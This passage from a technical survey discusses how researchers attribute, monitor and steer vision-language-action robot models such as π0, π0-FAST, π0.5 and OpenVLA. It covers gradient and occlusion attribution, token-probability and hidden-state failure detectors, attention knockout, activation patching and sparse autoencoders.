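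Researchers have also reduced a whole continuous action to one number. *STAR* (2026) averages the predicted actions, holds the direction of this average constant and uses the component along that direction as F. Its maps show which pixels support movement in the predicted direction. *GRAF-VLA* (Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis, 2026) sums the squares of all outputs across all denoising steps and cuts the gradient between steps. It scales the action module's attention map at each step to the same total, which limits the imbalance described above.

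Using the sum of squares on π0 would make the map depend on the noise, because the gradient of v² is 2v times the gradient of v. For a command of 0.8, the first velocity is 1.2 if the noise is −0.4, but 0 if the noise is 0.8. In the second case, the command would get no weight in the first step, although the robot's motion is the same. Agrawal and colleagues use the same noise when they compare methods, so their comparisons are fair.

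They tested their maps on Evo-1, a smaller VLA that also uses flow matching. If a map is right, hiding the patches it ranks highest should reduce success the most. On the 50 simulated tasks of Meta-World, hiding the top 10% in their map reduced success to 18.8%, compared with 35.4% for the better of two maps based on attention alone and 65.8% for random patches. On LIBERO, success was lower with the better attention map (41.5%) than with theirs (59.5%). Gradients through a flow-matching model can therefore find important regions, though not always better than attention alone.

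### What the score of a FAST token is about

A log-probability is easy to obtain from π0-FAST but harder to interpret, because a FAST token doesn't stand for a command. In the earlier example of an arm that moves through 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8, the token [−6] holds the arm's second coefficient. Changing a coefficient by one unit changes the command at time step t by

Δaₜ = 0.1 · sₖ · cos(πk(2t + 1) / 2H)

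For four time steps and k = 1, changing −6 to −5 gives

| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the arm's command | +0.065 | +0.027 | −0.027 | −0.065 |

The arm starts a little higher and ends a little lower, while its average position stays the same. The token therefore represents a steady sweep across the whole chunk. If an attribution method attributes [−6] mostly to a cup in the image, the cup made a sweep of this size likely, but this doesn't show that the cup mattered at any particular moment.

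A merged token such as [8, 20], which covers both the arm and the gripper, is even harder to attribute. An image patch that affects only the gripper can raise the token's probability as much as one that affects only the arm. Because the vocabulary is public, a researcher can partly fix this by adding up the probabilities of all tokens that begin with 8 and using the logarithm of the sum as F. This gives the log-probability that the arm's coefficient is 8, whatever follows. For the gripper, the calculation must also include the case in which the model writes [8] alone and puts the 20 in the next token.

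OpenVLA's tokens are simpler to explain because each one sets one value in one command. An engineer can find which image patches made the model raise the arm at a given moment by attributing the log-probability of a single token.

Another problem with both kinds of token is that the log-probability doesn't reflect how similar two motions are. Suppose π0-FAST gives [−6] a probability of 0.8 and [−5] the remaining 0.2, and hiding a patch reduces the 0.8 to 0.4. The log-probability of [−6] falls by 0.69 wherever the lost probability goes. If it goes to [−5], the arm will at most make a slightly shorter sweep, but if it goes to [6], the arm may move in the opposite direction.

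### How earlier tokens take the credit

Each token's score also depends on the tokens before it, which can hide the influence of the input. Imagine that the instruction contains the word "left" and that the first two tokens both describe a motion to the left:

| Probability | With "left" | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Second token, after the first | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Second token, whatever comes first | 0.88 | 0.49 |

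Occlusion gives the word a score of log(0.90/0.50) = 0.59 for the first token and zero for the second. Yet the second token would be much rarer without the word, as the last row shows. (The example assumes that the second token never follows any other first token.) The word influences the second token through the first, and occlusion attributes that influence entirely to the first token.

π0 has a similar problem at late denoising steps, when the noisy chunk already shows which side the arm will take. There, the analyst can trace the gradient back to the beginning. This isn't possible in π0-FAST, because picking a token is a jump from one symbol to another and has no useful gradient. For tracing a finished motion back to the input, continuous output has the advantage.

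The simplest remedy in π0-FAST is to explain the whole chunk by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. In the example, this credits the word with 0.59 once, but the result is coarser because it applies to the whole chunk. To explain a single token and still include the word's indirect influence, a researcher can remove the word, have the model generate several beginnings of the chunk, and average the probability of the second token over them.

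Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, deal with interference of another kind. When a vision-language model describes a table, the image map for "fork" may also light up at the plate, because "plate" came earlier in the sentence. They subtract a weighted mixture of the earlier tokens' maps:

refined map = max(0, Aₖ − s · Σⱼ rⱼAⱼ)

where Aₖ is the map of token k, rⱼ is the relevance of the earlier token j, scaled so that all relevances add up to one, and s is a factor fitted by least squares. For captions, the refined maps match the outlines of the named objects better than those of earlier methods.

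Neither the method nor this test suits robot motion very well. All the tokens of a grasp may depend on the same cup, so subtracting the earlier maps could remove evidence that matters. The maps come from multiplying the hidden states at the image positions by the token's row in the output matrix, but in π0-FAST the action tokens never use the final hidden states at those positions. A high score would show that a patch resembles the token in the model's vocabulary, without showing that the patch influenced the token.

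### Attributing the difference in motion

Several of these problems become smaller if the analyst explains a difference in motion instead of a token's score. The procedure has four steps:

1. Pick a token and an alternative that holds the same number of coefficients, so that the later ones stay in place.
2. Decode the chunk with each of the two tokens and subtract one motion from the other.
3. Use log p(a) − log p(b) as F and attribute it to the input.
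4. Report the result together with the decoded difference.

For [−6] and [6], the analyst would learn which inputs favored an upward sweep from 0.01 to 0.79 over a downward sweep of the same size. To cover more than two alternatives, we can use the expected value of a physical quantity:

F = Σ_b p(b) · m(b)

m(b) could be the distance from the arm's first position to its last if the model writes token b. In the example with the hidden patch, the expected distance falls by 0.05 if the lost probability goes to [−5], but by 0.63 if it goes to [6]. The log-probability falls by 0.69 in both cases.

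The analyst also has to decide whether to keep the later tokens or let the model regenerate them. Keeping them isolates the effect of the swapped token, while regenerating them includes the model's reaction to the swap, which can be large. In an experiment from *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention*, π0-FAST controlled a real robot arm, four blocks sat around a bowl, and the instruction didn't specify which block to pick up. The researchers replaced the first tokens with those of a movement toward one block and let the model finish the chunk. The arm took the intended block in 38% of trials when one token was replaced, not far above the 25% expected by chance, and in every trial when two were replaced.

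When the researchers moved the two tokens later in the sequence, the arm followed the intended direction less often but still put a block in the bowl. The choice of block therefore depends mostly on the first few tokens of a chunk, not on the first token alone, so an attribution study of that choice should treat those tokens as a group.

### Gradients and real interventions

No published study seems to have attributed single action tokens of π0-FAST to the model's inputs. *Verifier-free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models* comes closest. For each token, it measures how far the model's probabilities shift when the instruction, the joint angles or both are hidden. This amounts to occlusion, except that it compares the whole probability distribution rather than the probability of one token. In a successful simulated pick-and-place episode, hiding the joint angles caused the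 largest shifts while the robot was aligning its gripper, grasping the object and placing it.

That pattern makes sense, since these are the moments when the arm's exact position matters. But the researchers adapted the method to select the best of several chunks. They flattened the probabilities for the incomplete input. They also trained a version of the model on examples with missing inputs, because an ordinary model often produces unintended actions when inputs are missing. The measured shifts are therefore not a clean attribution for the original π0-FAST.

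Evidence from related models suggests that interventions are more reliable than gradients. Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026), in *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, studied four models that guide a robot through a building by choosing among "forward", "left", "right" and "stop". They compared two methods: applying integrated gradients to the average log-probability of the output tokens, and blurring parts of the image to measure the change in the planned path. People had marked the relevant image regions for 200 decisions, and blurring matched these regions better for all four models. Of the 1% of pixels that each method ranked highest, 48 to 66% lay in the marked regions with blurring, compared with 42 to 52% with integrated gradients.

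The marks show what people consider relevant, though, so a correct map would score badly if the model relied on something irrelevant. The team also tried the token maps of Li and colleagues. These worked for tokens such as "stairs" and "door" but became diffuse for "move forward", which doesn't correspond to any object in the image. Most FAST tokens probably have the same problem.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) developed the blurring method on π0.5 in *Embodied Interpretability*. They blur random sets of patches and score each patch by the average squared change in the predicted action over the runs in which it was blurred. If a model's actions followed a bell curve of fixed width, this squared change would be proportional to the change in the probability distribution, so it would serve the same purpose as log-probabilities in π0-FAST. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this argument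 fails when several different motions are possible, as with the obstacle. The method is too slow to run during control, since one map from 100 blurred versions takes 5.18 seconds and a normal prediction takes 0.079 seconds.

They then measured what share of the most influential patches lay on irrelevant things such as the background. Across 41 simulated tasks, this share correlated with lower success (a correlation of −0.77). That makes the measure useful for spotting likely failures, but it doesn't establish that reliance on the background caused them. The tasks ranged from familiar to entirely new, and an unfamiliar scene could cause both the failures and the higher share.

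Wulff and Cangelosi tested the gradients directly. They drew 10,000 time steps from recorded demonstrations of LIBERO-Long and changed the instructions in five ways: a synonym, a more general word, a reversed direction, an object that wasn't in the scene, or no instruction at all. Their number to explain, F, was the flow-matching loss, the squared error of the predicted velocity measured against the demonstration. At each layer of the action expert, they estimated what would happen if they restored the hidden state h from the run with the original instruction:

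estimated effect = (h_original − h_changed) · ∂F/∂h

This shortcut, attribution patching, needs two forward passes and one backward pass to estimate the effects of patching at every layer. At selected layers of GR00T N1.7, the estimates had a correlation of 0.946 with the effects measured by actual patching. In π0.5 the correlation was 0.089, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The estimates were least accurate for instructions with reversed directions. At layers 2, 3, 5 and 14 of π0.5, they lay between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the measured effects were strongly negative, down to about −0.35. By the paper's formula, a negative value means that restoring the original instruction reduced the error, as one would expect. The paper's discussion of the last layers interprets the sign the opposite way, but the estimates and measurements disagree under either reading. The finding that direction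 words have the largest effects in π0.5's early layers comes from these estimates, so it needs confirmation. In GR00T, where the estimates are more trustworthy, naming an object absent from the scene had almost the same effect as using a synonym.

π0's action expert closely resembles π0.5's, so gradient maps for π0 also need checking against real interventions. Whether gradients work better in π0-FAST is unknown. The choice of F could improve too. An error relative to the old demonstration rises both when the model is confused and when it correctly obeys the reversed instruction. If demonstrations exist for both directions, a researcher could measure whether the velocity shifts from one toward the other. In π0-FAST, the difference between the log-probabilities of the two tokenized demonstrations would serve the same purpose.

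### Blocking the routes to the motion

Shi and colleagues used attention knockout to find out how images and words reach the motion in π0.5 and OpenVLA. Their number was the success rate over 200 simulated episodes per set of tasks. The table gives it in percent for knockouts in all layers:

| Model | Blocked attention | Long | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | None | 93.5 | 96.0 | 98.5 | 99.5 |
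| π0.5 | From motion to words | 39.0 | 96.5 | 99.0 | 98.0 |
| π0.5 | From motion to images | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| π0.5 | Between words and images | 0.0 | 11.5 | 77.0 | 71.5 |
| π0.5 | Between words and images, and from motion to words | 71.5 | 10.5 | 70.5 | 46.0 |
| OpenVLA | None | 58.0 | 74.5 | 75.5 | 74.0 |
| OpenVLA | From motion to text | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA | From motion to images | 1.0 | 16.0 | 44.0 | 32.5 |

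They conclude that π0.5 depends mainly on the route from images to motion, which limits the role of language, while OpenVLA needs both images and text. But on LIBERO-Goal, where only the instruction tells the tasks apart, blocking π0.5's direct route from words to motion did no harm, while blocking attention between words and images reduced success to 11.5%. The instruction apparently reaches the action expert through the image positions, which have already taken in information from the words. A researcher who tested only the direct route would wrongly conclude that the instruction doesn't matter.

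Another risk is that part of the damage in a knockout experiment can come from the disturbance itself. On LIBERO-Long, separating words from images reduced success to zero, but blocking the words as well brought it back to 71.5%. If the robot had failed only for lack of information, removing more would not have helped. The separated words probably produced unusual hidden states that misled the action expert.

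OpenVLA's dependence on text may come mostly from its attention pattern rather than its action tokens. Its images come before the text, and each position can attend only to earlier ones, so the text positions can collect information from the images but the image positions never receive the instruction. Blocking the text therefore removes all access to the instruction, along with some visual information. In π0-FAST, as in π0.5, images and text attend to each other, so its knockout results might resemble π0.5's even though it outputs action tokens.

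Testing this with log-probabilities would take little compute. For each blocked route, one forward pass over a recorded chunk gives the change in every token's score, without running simulated episodes. Measuring success rates would still be necessary to tell whether those changes affect the task, since a robot can often correct a small error in the next chunk.

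## Token probabilities as a warning of failure

Language models are often wrong where they give their own words a low probability. A robot might similarly stop or call for help when π0-FAST gives its own action tokens a low probability. This warning would require almost no extra computation, because the model already calculates the probabilities to pick each token.

### Scores from a single run

*SAFE* (2025), a study of failure detection in π0, π0-FAST and OpenVLA, tests four ways to reduce the probabilities of a chunk's m tokens to one number. Let pᵢ be the probability of the token that the model picked at position i. The entropy at that position is

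Hᵢ = −Σᵥ p(v) log p(v)

where the sum runs over all vocabulary entries v. Entropy is zero if one entry has all the probability, and log 2, or 0.69, if two entries have half each.

| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Maximum negative log-probability | maxᵢ (−log pᵢ) |
| Average negative log-probability | −(1/m) Σᵢ log pᵢ |
| Maximum entropy | maxᵢ Hᵢ |
| Average entropy | (1/m) Σᵢ Hᵢ |

Maximum and average entropy can rank chunks differently. Suppose a chunk has 30 tokens, and the model splits its probability evenly between two options at one position but is certain everywhere else. The maximum entropy is 0.69 and the average is 0.02. A chunk with an entropy of 0.1 at every position has a lower maximum but a higher average. Averaging over a whole run hides short spikes in entropy even more. *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026) points out that a failing run may show only a short spike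 near the start of the failure, while a successful run can contain harmless stretches of high entropy.

### Uncertainty in a flow model

π0 has no token probabilities. The usual substitute is to generate several chunks from different noise and measure how much they differ:

spread = Σⱼ Var(aⱼ)

Here j runs over all the values in a chunk, and the variance is across the sampled chunks. The same score works for π0-FAST if the model draws its tokens at random. In *SAFE*, generating ten chunks instead of one took 1.52 times as long with π0 and 2.21 times as long with π0-FAST.

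A flow model does define a probability density for every chunk A:

log p(A | o) = log N(ε) − ∫₀¹ ∇·v(X(τ), o) dτ

N(ε) is the density of the starting noise under a normal distribution. The divergence ∇·v adds up, over all numbers in the chunk, how much each number's velocity changes when that number changes. A negative divergence means that nearby noise samples move closer together, which raises the density. For example, if the flow compresses one number from a standard deviation of 1 to 0.1, the integral is log 0.1 = −2.3, and the density rises tenfold.

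This calculation takes a lot of computation because of the divergence. In the released version of π0, a chunk has 1,600 numbers, so an exact result needs 1,600 derivatives at each of the ten denoising steps, or 16,000 in total. Using random directions can reduce the number of derivatives, but it gives a noisy estimate. Researchers who build failure detectors for π0 and π0.5 have mostly used sampled chunks or hidden states instead.

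### Token scores against hidden states

*SAFE* also proposes its own detector, a small network that takes hidden states from the robot model's last layer and predicts whether the run will fail. One version is a feed-forward network that adds up its scores over time. The other is an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from step to step.

The researchers ran each robot model 50 times on each of the ten tasks in LIBERO-Long. OpenVLA succeeded in 53.7% of runs, π0-FAST in 60.2% and π0 in 85.2%. The researchers trained the detectors on runs from seven tasks and tested them on the other three, repeating this with three different splits. Failed runs last until the time limit, so a detector could do well just by counting steps. To prevent this, they scored each run only up to the length of the shortest run of the same task.

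They also collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs of π0-FAST for each of 13 tasks on a real robot arm. The table gives the ROC-AUC on unseen tasks, which is the chance, in percent, that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing would give 50.

| Score | OpenVLA | π0-FAST | π0 | π0-FAST, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum negative log-probability | 53.8 | 69.4 | – | 48.6 |
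| Average negative log-probability | 51.6 | 58.0 | – | 47.3 |
| Maximum entropy | 53.1 | 63.0 | – | 53.5 |
| Average entropy | 50.0 | 58.6 | – | 46.1 |
| Spread of ten samples | 65.4 | 74.5 | 75.2 | – |
| Hidden states, feed-forward | 73.5 | 80.4 | 73.3 | 64.2 |
| Hidden states, LSTM | 72.5 | 84.5 | 71.1 | 58.7 |

The token scores were close to chance for OpenVLA and for π0-FAST on the real arm. The 69.4 for π0-FAST in simulation is higher, but its standard deviation across splits was 13.6. Sample spread beat all four token scores in both tokenized models, and the hidden-state detectors did better still. For π0, sample spread and the hidden-state detectors did about equally well.

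Most failure-detection methods scored higher on π0-FAST than on π0 or OpenVLA in simulation. On LIBERO, π0-FAST mostly fails by producing unstable commands that move the arm into odd positions outside the camera's view. These failures are easy to notice, so the higher scores don't mean that tokens make failures easier to detect.

The feed-forward detector could flag failures of π0 and π0-FAST before a human annotator would have stepped in. The researchers set its threshold to limit false alarms to 15% of successful runs. For π0-FAST, it flagged 40% of the failures after the first time step. The researchers give no comparable lead time for OpenVLA, where the hidden-state detectors offered the best trade-off between accuracy and early warning.

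After one time step the robot has hardly moved, so the detector has probably recognized a difficult task or starting scene rather than a mistake. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, using SmolVLA, a small flow-matching model. They found that the usual tests on LIBERO-Long mainly reward a score for recognizing which tasks the training data cover well, and do little to measure whether it can predict which attempts at the same task will fail. On the real arm, every task had equal numbers of successes and failures, so recognizing a hard task didn't help, which may be one reason the best detector reached only 64.2 there.

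### Using the whole sequence of probabilities

Taking the maximum or average of the tokens' uncertainty loses their order. Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) kept that order in *INSIGHT*. They adapted π0-FAST to a toy kitchen and trained a small transformer to decide, for each chunk, whether the robot needed help. The transformer received each token's entropy, negative log-probability and two other measures of uncertainty. An expert had labeled the chunks that didn't advance the task.

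In familiar conditions, the transformer judged 88.7% of the chunks correctly, compared with 48.4% for a fixed threshold on entropy. With moved or unfamiliar objects, the transformer judged 68.6% correctly and the threshold 49.9%. The comparison puts the threshold at a slight disadvantage, because Karli and colleagues set it to miss at most a fifth of the cases that needed help, which leads to many false alarms.

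In failed runs, the transformer first triggered a request for help after 5.6 chunks on average, compared with 6.9 for a threshold calibrated on whole runs. But the transformer also triggered more unnecessary requests, 0.71 per successful run compared with 0.46 for the threshold.

Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, trained recurrent networks to predict at every time step t the probability fₜ that the run would succeed. Their loss was

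Σₜ (fₜ − fₜ₊₁)² + (f_T − y)²

where T is the last time step and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Each prediction learns to match the next one, and the last learns to match the outcome. Reinforcement learning uses the same idea to estimate future rewards. They tested OpenVLA, π0-FAST, π0 and UniVLA, another model that uses cosine-transformed tokens. The table gives the ROC-AUC on unseen tasks for the first three.

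| Input to the detector | OpenVLA | π0-FAST | π0 | π0-FAST, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed token score | 55.8 | 63.5 | – | 50.0 |
| Token outputs, trained network | 72.7 | 83.4 | – | 57.4 |
| Hidden states, trained network | 65.1 | 85.5 | 82.9 | 68.4 |

The token outputs therefore contain more information about failure than the fixed scores capture, but for π0-FAST this information may not reflect the model's uncertainty. The trained network received the vocabulary scores uᵥ · h from before the softmax. A full list of these scores would determine the last hidden state h almost completely, so a detector that uses them has much the same information as one that uses hidden states. Unlike the fixed scores, the network must be trained on recorded successes and failures. Failure can also be detected without tokens, as π0's score of 82.9 shows.

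### What the entropy of a FAST token measures

One reason for the weak token scores may be that, as with attribution, they ignore how much the possible motions differ. Take the earlier chunk of four time steps, in which the arm moves through 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8 while the gripper stays at 1. Suppose that π0-FAST splits its probability evenly between two options at one position and is certain about the rest:

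| Two equally likely options | Entropy | Largest difference between the motions |
|---|---|---|
| The arm's highest-frequency coefficient is 0 or 1 | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| The arm's second coefficient is −6 or 6 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| The chunk starts with [8, 20], or with [8] and [19] | 0.69 | 0.05 |

In the first case, the arm follows the same path with a slightly different wiggle. In the second, it moves in opposite directions, perhaps toward two different objects. In the third, the tokens and their number differ, but the gripper moves only from 1 to 0.95. The first two cases are equally uncertain by all four token scores. OpenVLA's tokens have the same problem.

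Entropy also depends on the tokenizer. *Beyond Reconstruction Error* (2026) compares two tokenizers on robot data and finds that the one based on a cosine transform has 0.75 bits less entropy per position, although it reproduces the motions less accurately. An entropy threshold that works for one tokenizer may therefore not work for another.

A researcher could instead use the token probabilities to calculate a standard deviation for each coefficient. This would be 0.05 in the first case and 0.6 in the second, which reflects the difference in motion. This method works only when the possible tokens cover the same coefficients, as in these two cases. In the third case, the researcher would have to sample whole chunks, decode them and measure their spread. The better results for sample spread in *SAFE* fit this explanation but don't prove it.

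Uncertainty about the motion can also be harmless. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues give the example of demonstrators who open and close an empty gripper at random while the arm moves. A model that imitates them will be uncertain about the gripper, but the task will succeed either way. Similarly, π0's sampled actions vary widely when the robot can pass an obstacle on either side.

Missing a failure is more dangerous than raising a false alarm. When Li moved the target objects in LIBERO, π0 and π0-FAST still sent the robot to the original positions in every run. A model that repeats motions learned in training may assign its tokens a high probability, and those probabilities would then give no warning.

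### Detectors that don't need tokens

Sampling from a single model shows which motions it might produce, but not whether its training data prepared it for the situation. To test its preparation, Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, kept π0.5's noise fixed, made small random changes to its weights, and measured how much the predictions of five versions of the model differed. If the training data clearly determine the right motion, these changes should make little difference to the predictions.

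They tested this on LIBERO tasks with objects in new positions. On the tasks based on LIBERO-Object, disagreement between the versions had a ROC-AUC of 64.0, while the spread of five samples had 48.4, slightly worse than guessing. The scores were closer on LIBERO-Spatial, at 96.1 and 94.3. The method doesn't depend on the output format, so it could in principle work for π0-FAST too.

Comparing chunks that the model has already produced takes less computation. When a robot executes only part of a chunk, the rest covers the same time steps as the start of the next one. In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) measure how well the two agree, on the assumption that a failing robot keeps changing its plan. They tested π0.5 and X-VLA, another flow-matching model, on real robots. In a block task with π0.5, the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, was 0.95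 for this measure and 0.60 for the entropy of 32 sampled chunks. On a drawer task, the measure scored lower (0.62, against 0.31 for entropy), so they combined it with a check for unusual hidden states. Sampling 32 chunks was too slow to run while the robot was moving.

Hidden-state detectors have improved as well. Training a detector to label every step of a failed run as a failure mislabels the steps before anything went wrong. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead mainly requires that the highest score in a failed run exceed the highest score in a successful one. On unseen LIBERO-Long tasks, its detector reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs without a false alarm) of 89.2% for π0 and 83.4% for OpenVLA, compared with 80.1% and 77.5% for the feed-forward detector from *SAFE*. The four token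 scores for OpenVLA stayed between 49% and 53%. On a real arm with π0.5, the new detector reached 91% and 97% on unseen tasks in two settings.

These detectors don't explain what went wrong. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, tried to explain failures in OpenVLA, π0.5 and LingBot-VLA, which also has an action expert. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites hidden states as a few active features, and named features after facts such as "bowl grasped". A name counted only if the fact was true at least 90% of the times the feature was active in new runs. A linear model then raised an alarm based on which named features were active and for how long. The features behind an alarm could show, for example, that the feature for closing the gripper was active while the one for being near the bowl was not.

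On four LIBERO tasks with displaced objects, this detector caught 99% of π0.5's failures, with false alarms in 3% of successful runs. Its median alarm came 10 steps after the failure began. A similar detector that used the full hidden states caught 95%, with false alarms in 6% and a median delay of 25 steps. The explanations, which were short notes a language model wrote from the active features, were less reliable. They gave the right type of failure for only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures.

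On a real robot running π0.5, the main version of the detector reached a ROC-AUC of 70 on one task and 60 on another, and neither result was clearly better than guessing. The operator had ended failing attempts about two seconds after they went wrong, so the detector had little to learn from.

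## Tools that work on hidden states in both designs

The best failure detectors in the previous section read hidden states directly, without turning them into words or action tokens. Linear probes, sparse autoencoders, activation patching and most forms of steering don't need a vocabulary either. They treat a hidden state as a list of numbers, and both models have plenty of those. What differs is how a researcher chooses which hidden states to use:

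| Choice | π0 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Position | An action slot, tied to one time step | An action token, whose joints and frequencies depend on earlier tokens |
| Layer | 18 in the backbone, 18 in the action expert | 18 in the backbone |
| Pass through the network | Ten denoising steps in the action expert, one pass in the backbone | One pass for each new token |
| Randomness | Noise, which has to match between runs | None, if the model always picks the most probable token |

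Position matters most when a researcher compares two runs. Slot 10 in π0 always describes the tenth time step, but the tenth token in π0-FAST may describe the arm's second coefficient in one run and the gripper's third in another. Swapping the hidden states of those two tokens could therefore mix up joints. A researcher can avoid this by matching tokens that cover the same coefficients. Image and word positions line up in both models as long as the two instructions have the same number of tokens.

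### Linear probes

A linear probe predicts a quantity y, such as the height of the gripper, from a hidden state h:

ŷ = w · h + b

Researchers fit w and b on recorded runs and test the probe on others. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* used probes to identify which LIBERO-Goal task π0.5 was performing. Their accuracy rose from 56% at the backbone's first layer to 76% at its fourteenth, but stayed near 65% in the action expert. Other probes accounted for 97 to 98% of the variation in the robot's commands, and when the researchers removed the directions w from the hidden states, the robot failed its tasks.

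The probe mentioned at the beginning, with over 99% accuracy, sorted prompts into types such as correct, empty or negated. Its accuracy shows that information about the prompt reaches the late layers. But telling an empty prompt from a normal one is much easier than linking the word "cup" to a cup in the image, so the result is weak evidence that the model has grounded the instruction.

### Copying hidden states from another run

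The same study extended activation patching from a single prediction to a whole episode. The researchers recorded π0.5's hidden states during one task. Then, at every prediction in a new task, they overwrote the hidden states of all 50 slots in the action expert's last two layers with the recorded ones.

In 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, the robot followed the old task's path, meaning that its commands pointed closer to the direction of the old task's commands than to the new task's. It completed the new task in 2.6% of episodes. In a separate test of 200 episodes, random vectors of the same length produced the old path about as often as expected by chance.

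The researchers conclude that π0.5 stores a task as a movement to fixed coordinates. The experiment can't establish this, because overwriting the last layer leaves the model almost nothing to decide. Only a normalization and the final linear map come after it, and both are the same in the two runs. The network therefore outputs the velocities it produced in the old task, whatever the camera shows. With these velocities, the ten denoising steps end at

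X(1) = A_old + (ε_new − ε_old)

where A_old is the old motion and the two ε are the starting noises. If a number went from a noise of −0.4 to a command of 0.8 in the old run, the steps add 1.2, and a new noise of 0.3 would end at 1.5. The researchers confirmed this in simulation. With the old noise, the commands matched the old ones exactly. With fresh noise, the error was 2.18 in one draw and 3.73 in another, although the action vector itself had a length of only 1.03. The 99.6% comes from runs with fresh noise, which probably averages out when one compares directions over a whole episode.

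This simpler account fits a test in which the researchers mixed the recorded states into the current ones instead of replacing them. At a share of 25%, 4 of 35 episodes followed the old task, and at 50%, 34 did. Because the states were mixed in two successive layers, the recorded ones had a total weight of roughly 44% in the first case and 75% in the second. The robot therefore switched tasks at about the point where the old motion began to outweigh the new one.

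On a real UR10e arm, with the recorded states and matched noise, π0.5 switched to the old task in 26 of 26 runs in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other, where the gripper often failed to grasp a soft toy. When the researchers moved the object by 10 to 15 cm, the arm still went to the old position in all 50 runs, as a replayed motion would. Without the recorded states, π0.5 reached for the object in its new position.

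Patching the backbone reveals more, because the action expert still has to produce the motion itself. For the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks, which share one scene, the researchers replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length. They then changed the hidden states at the positions of the instruction and counted how often π0.5 completed the intended task:

| Change to the hidden states | Successes in 150 runs |
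|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| States copied from runs with the true instruction | 137 |
| One direction added at every position | 113 |
| Random direction of the same length | 6 |
| Change taken from another task | 2 |
| None, but with the true instruction | 139 |

The single direction worked in the backbone's third layer, while earlier attempts in the tenth and fourteenth had failed. This extends Li's experiments with text latents in π0. The method also worked on three other models with continuous outputs, but not on OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA that outputs real numbers. The best edit there succeeded in 8 of 30 runs, compared with 6 for filler alone. π0-FAST shares π0's backbone design, in which words and images attend to each other, so the experiment would transfer to it without changing the action tokens.

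### Sparse autoencoders

A single number in a hidden state rarely has a clear meaning, and the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are meant to be easier to interpret. The SAE first calculates the features z and then rebuilds the hidden state from them:

z = TopK(W(h − b))

ĥ = Wᵀz + b

W has several times as many rows as h has numbers, and each row is one feature. TopK keeps the largest entries, usually 64, and sets the others to zero. Training brings the reconstruction ĥ as close to h as possible. To test whether the features capture what the robot needs, researchers insert the SAE into the running model so that later layers receive ĥ instead of h.

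In a flow model, the SAE can process each slot separately, or it can process the average over all slots and write the result back to every slot. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* compared the two methods on five models. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over layers and tasks.

| Model | No SAE | Separate slots | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, action expert | 89.9 | 81.3 | 3.3 |
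| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4 | 80.1 | 7.3 |
| X-VLA | 95.2 | 50.6 | 80.4 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9 | 80.0 | 82.6 |
| SmolVLA | 67.3 | 67.2 | 66.4 |

According to the researchers, averaging removes the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task. In π0.5, the noise could be another reason averaging causes problems. Each slot starts with different noise and needs its own velocity to remove it. If all slots have the same hidden state, they get nearly the same velocity, so the differences in their noise remain in the finished commands.

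The differences between models are less certain, because they depend on how the researchers write the result back. In the replacement method, every slot receives the reconstructed average. In the residual method, each slot seems to keep its own hidden state and receive only the change that the SAE made to the average:

hᵢ + SAE(h̄) − h̄

In matched tests of the averaged SAE, switching from replacement to the residual method raised success from 0 to 73% on OpenVLA-OFT, from 2 to 82% on GR00T and from 3 to 100% on X-VLA. The researchers state that all the averaged results in their comparison used replacement, but that is hard to reconcile with X-VLA's success rates of 80.4% in one test and 3% in the other. They did not try the residual method on π0.5. The lack of effect on SmolVLA may also have a simple cause, since the SAE there changed only the output of the feed-forward step and the rest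 of the hidden state bypassed it.

In π0.5's backbone, averaged SAEs failed in the first 14 layers but kept 60 to 85% success in the last four. The researchers take this as a sign that late hidden states vary little across positions. But the action expert reads keys and values from every layer, so a later change damages fewer of them, which could also explain the result. As in π0, a change to the last layer's output damages none, so Jin and colleagues left that layer out of their own tests of π0.5.

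### What features allow in flow models

Researchers have already used features to change what flow models do. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* summarizes two such studies on π0.5 with real DROID robots. Aiden Swann and colleagues used SAE features to steer which object the robot chose when the instruction was empty. Hugo Buurmeijer and colleagues fitted linear probes, then calculated the smallest change to the hidden state that would bring a probe's output to a desired value. Applying that change altered how the robot grasped and which object it picked.

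Changing a single feature often has too little effect or too much. In π0.5's action expert, switching off one feature had no effect in 54% of the tested combinations of concept and task, but at most layers it lowered success by 50 percentage points or more in at least 40% of them. Jin and colleagues also found that edits to single features barely affected the backbone, while most of the edits they chose by score made the action expert collapse.

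One possible reason is that an SAE feature has only one direction, whereas the position of a gripper has three dimensions. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) tests features that are small groups of directions:

x̂ = Σ z_g D_g

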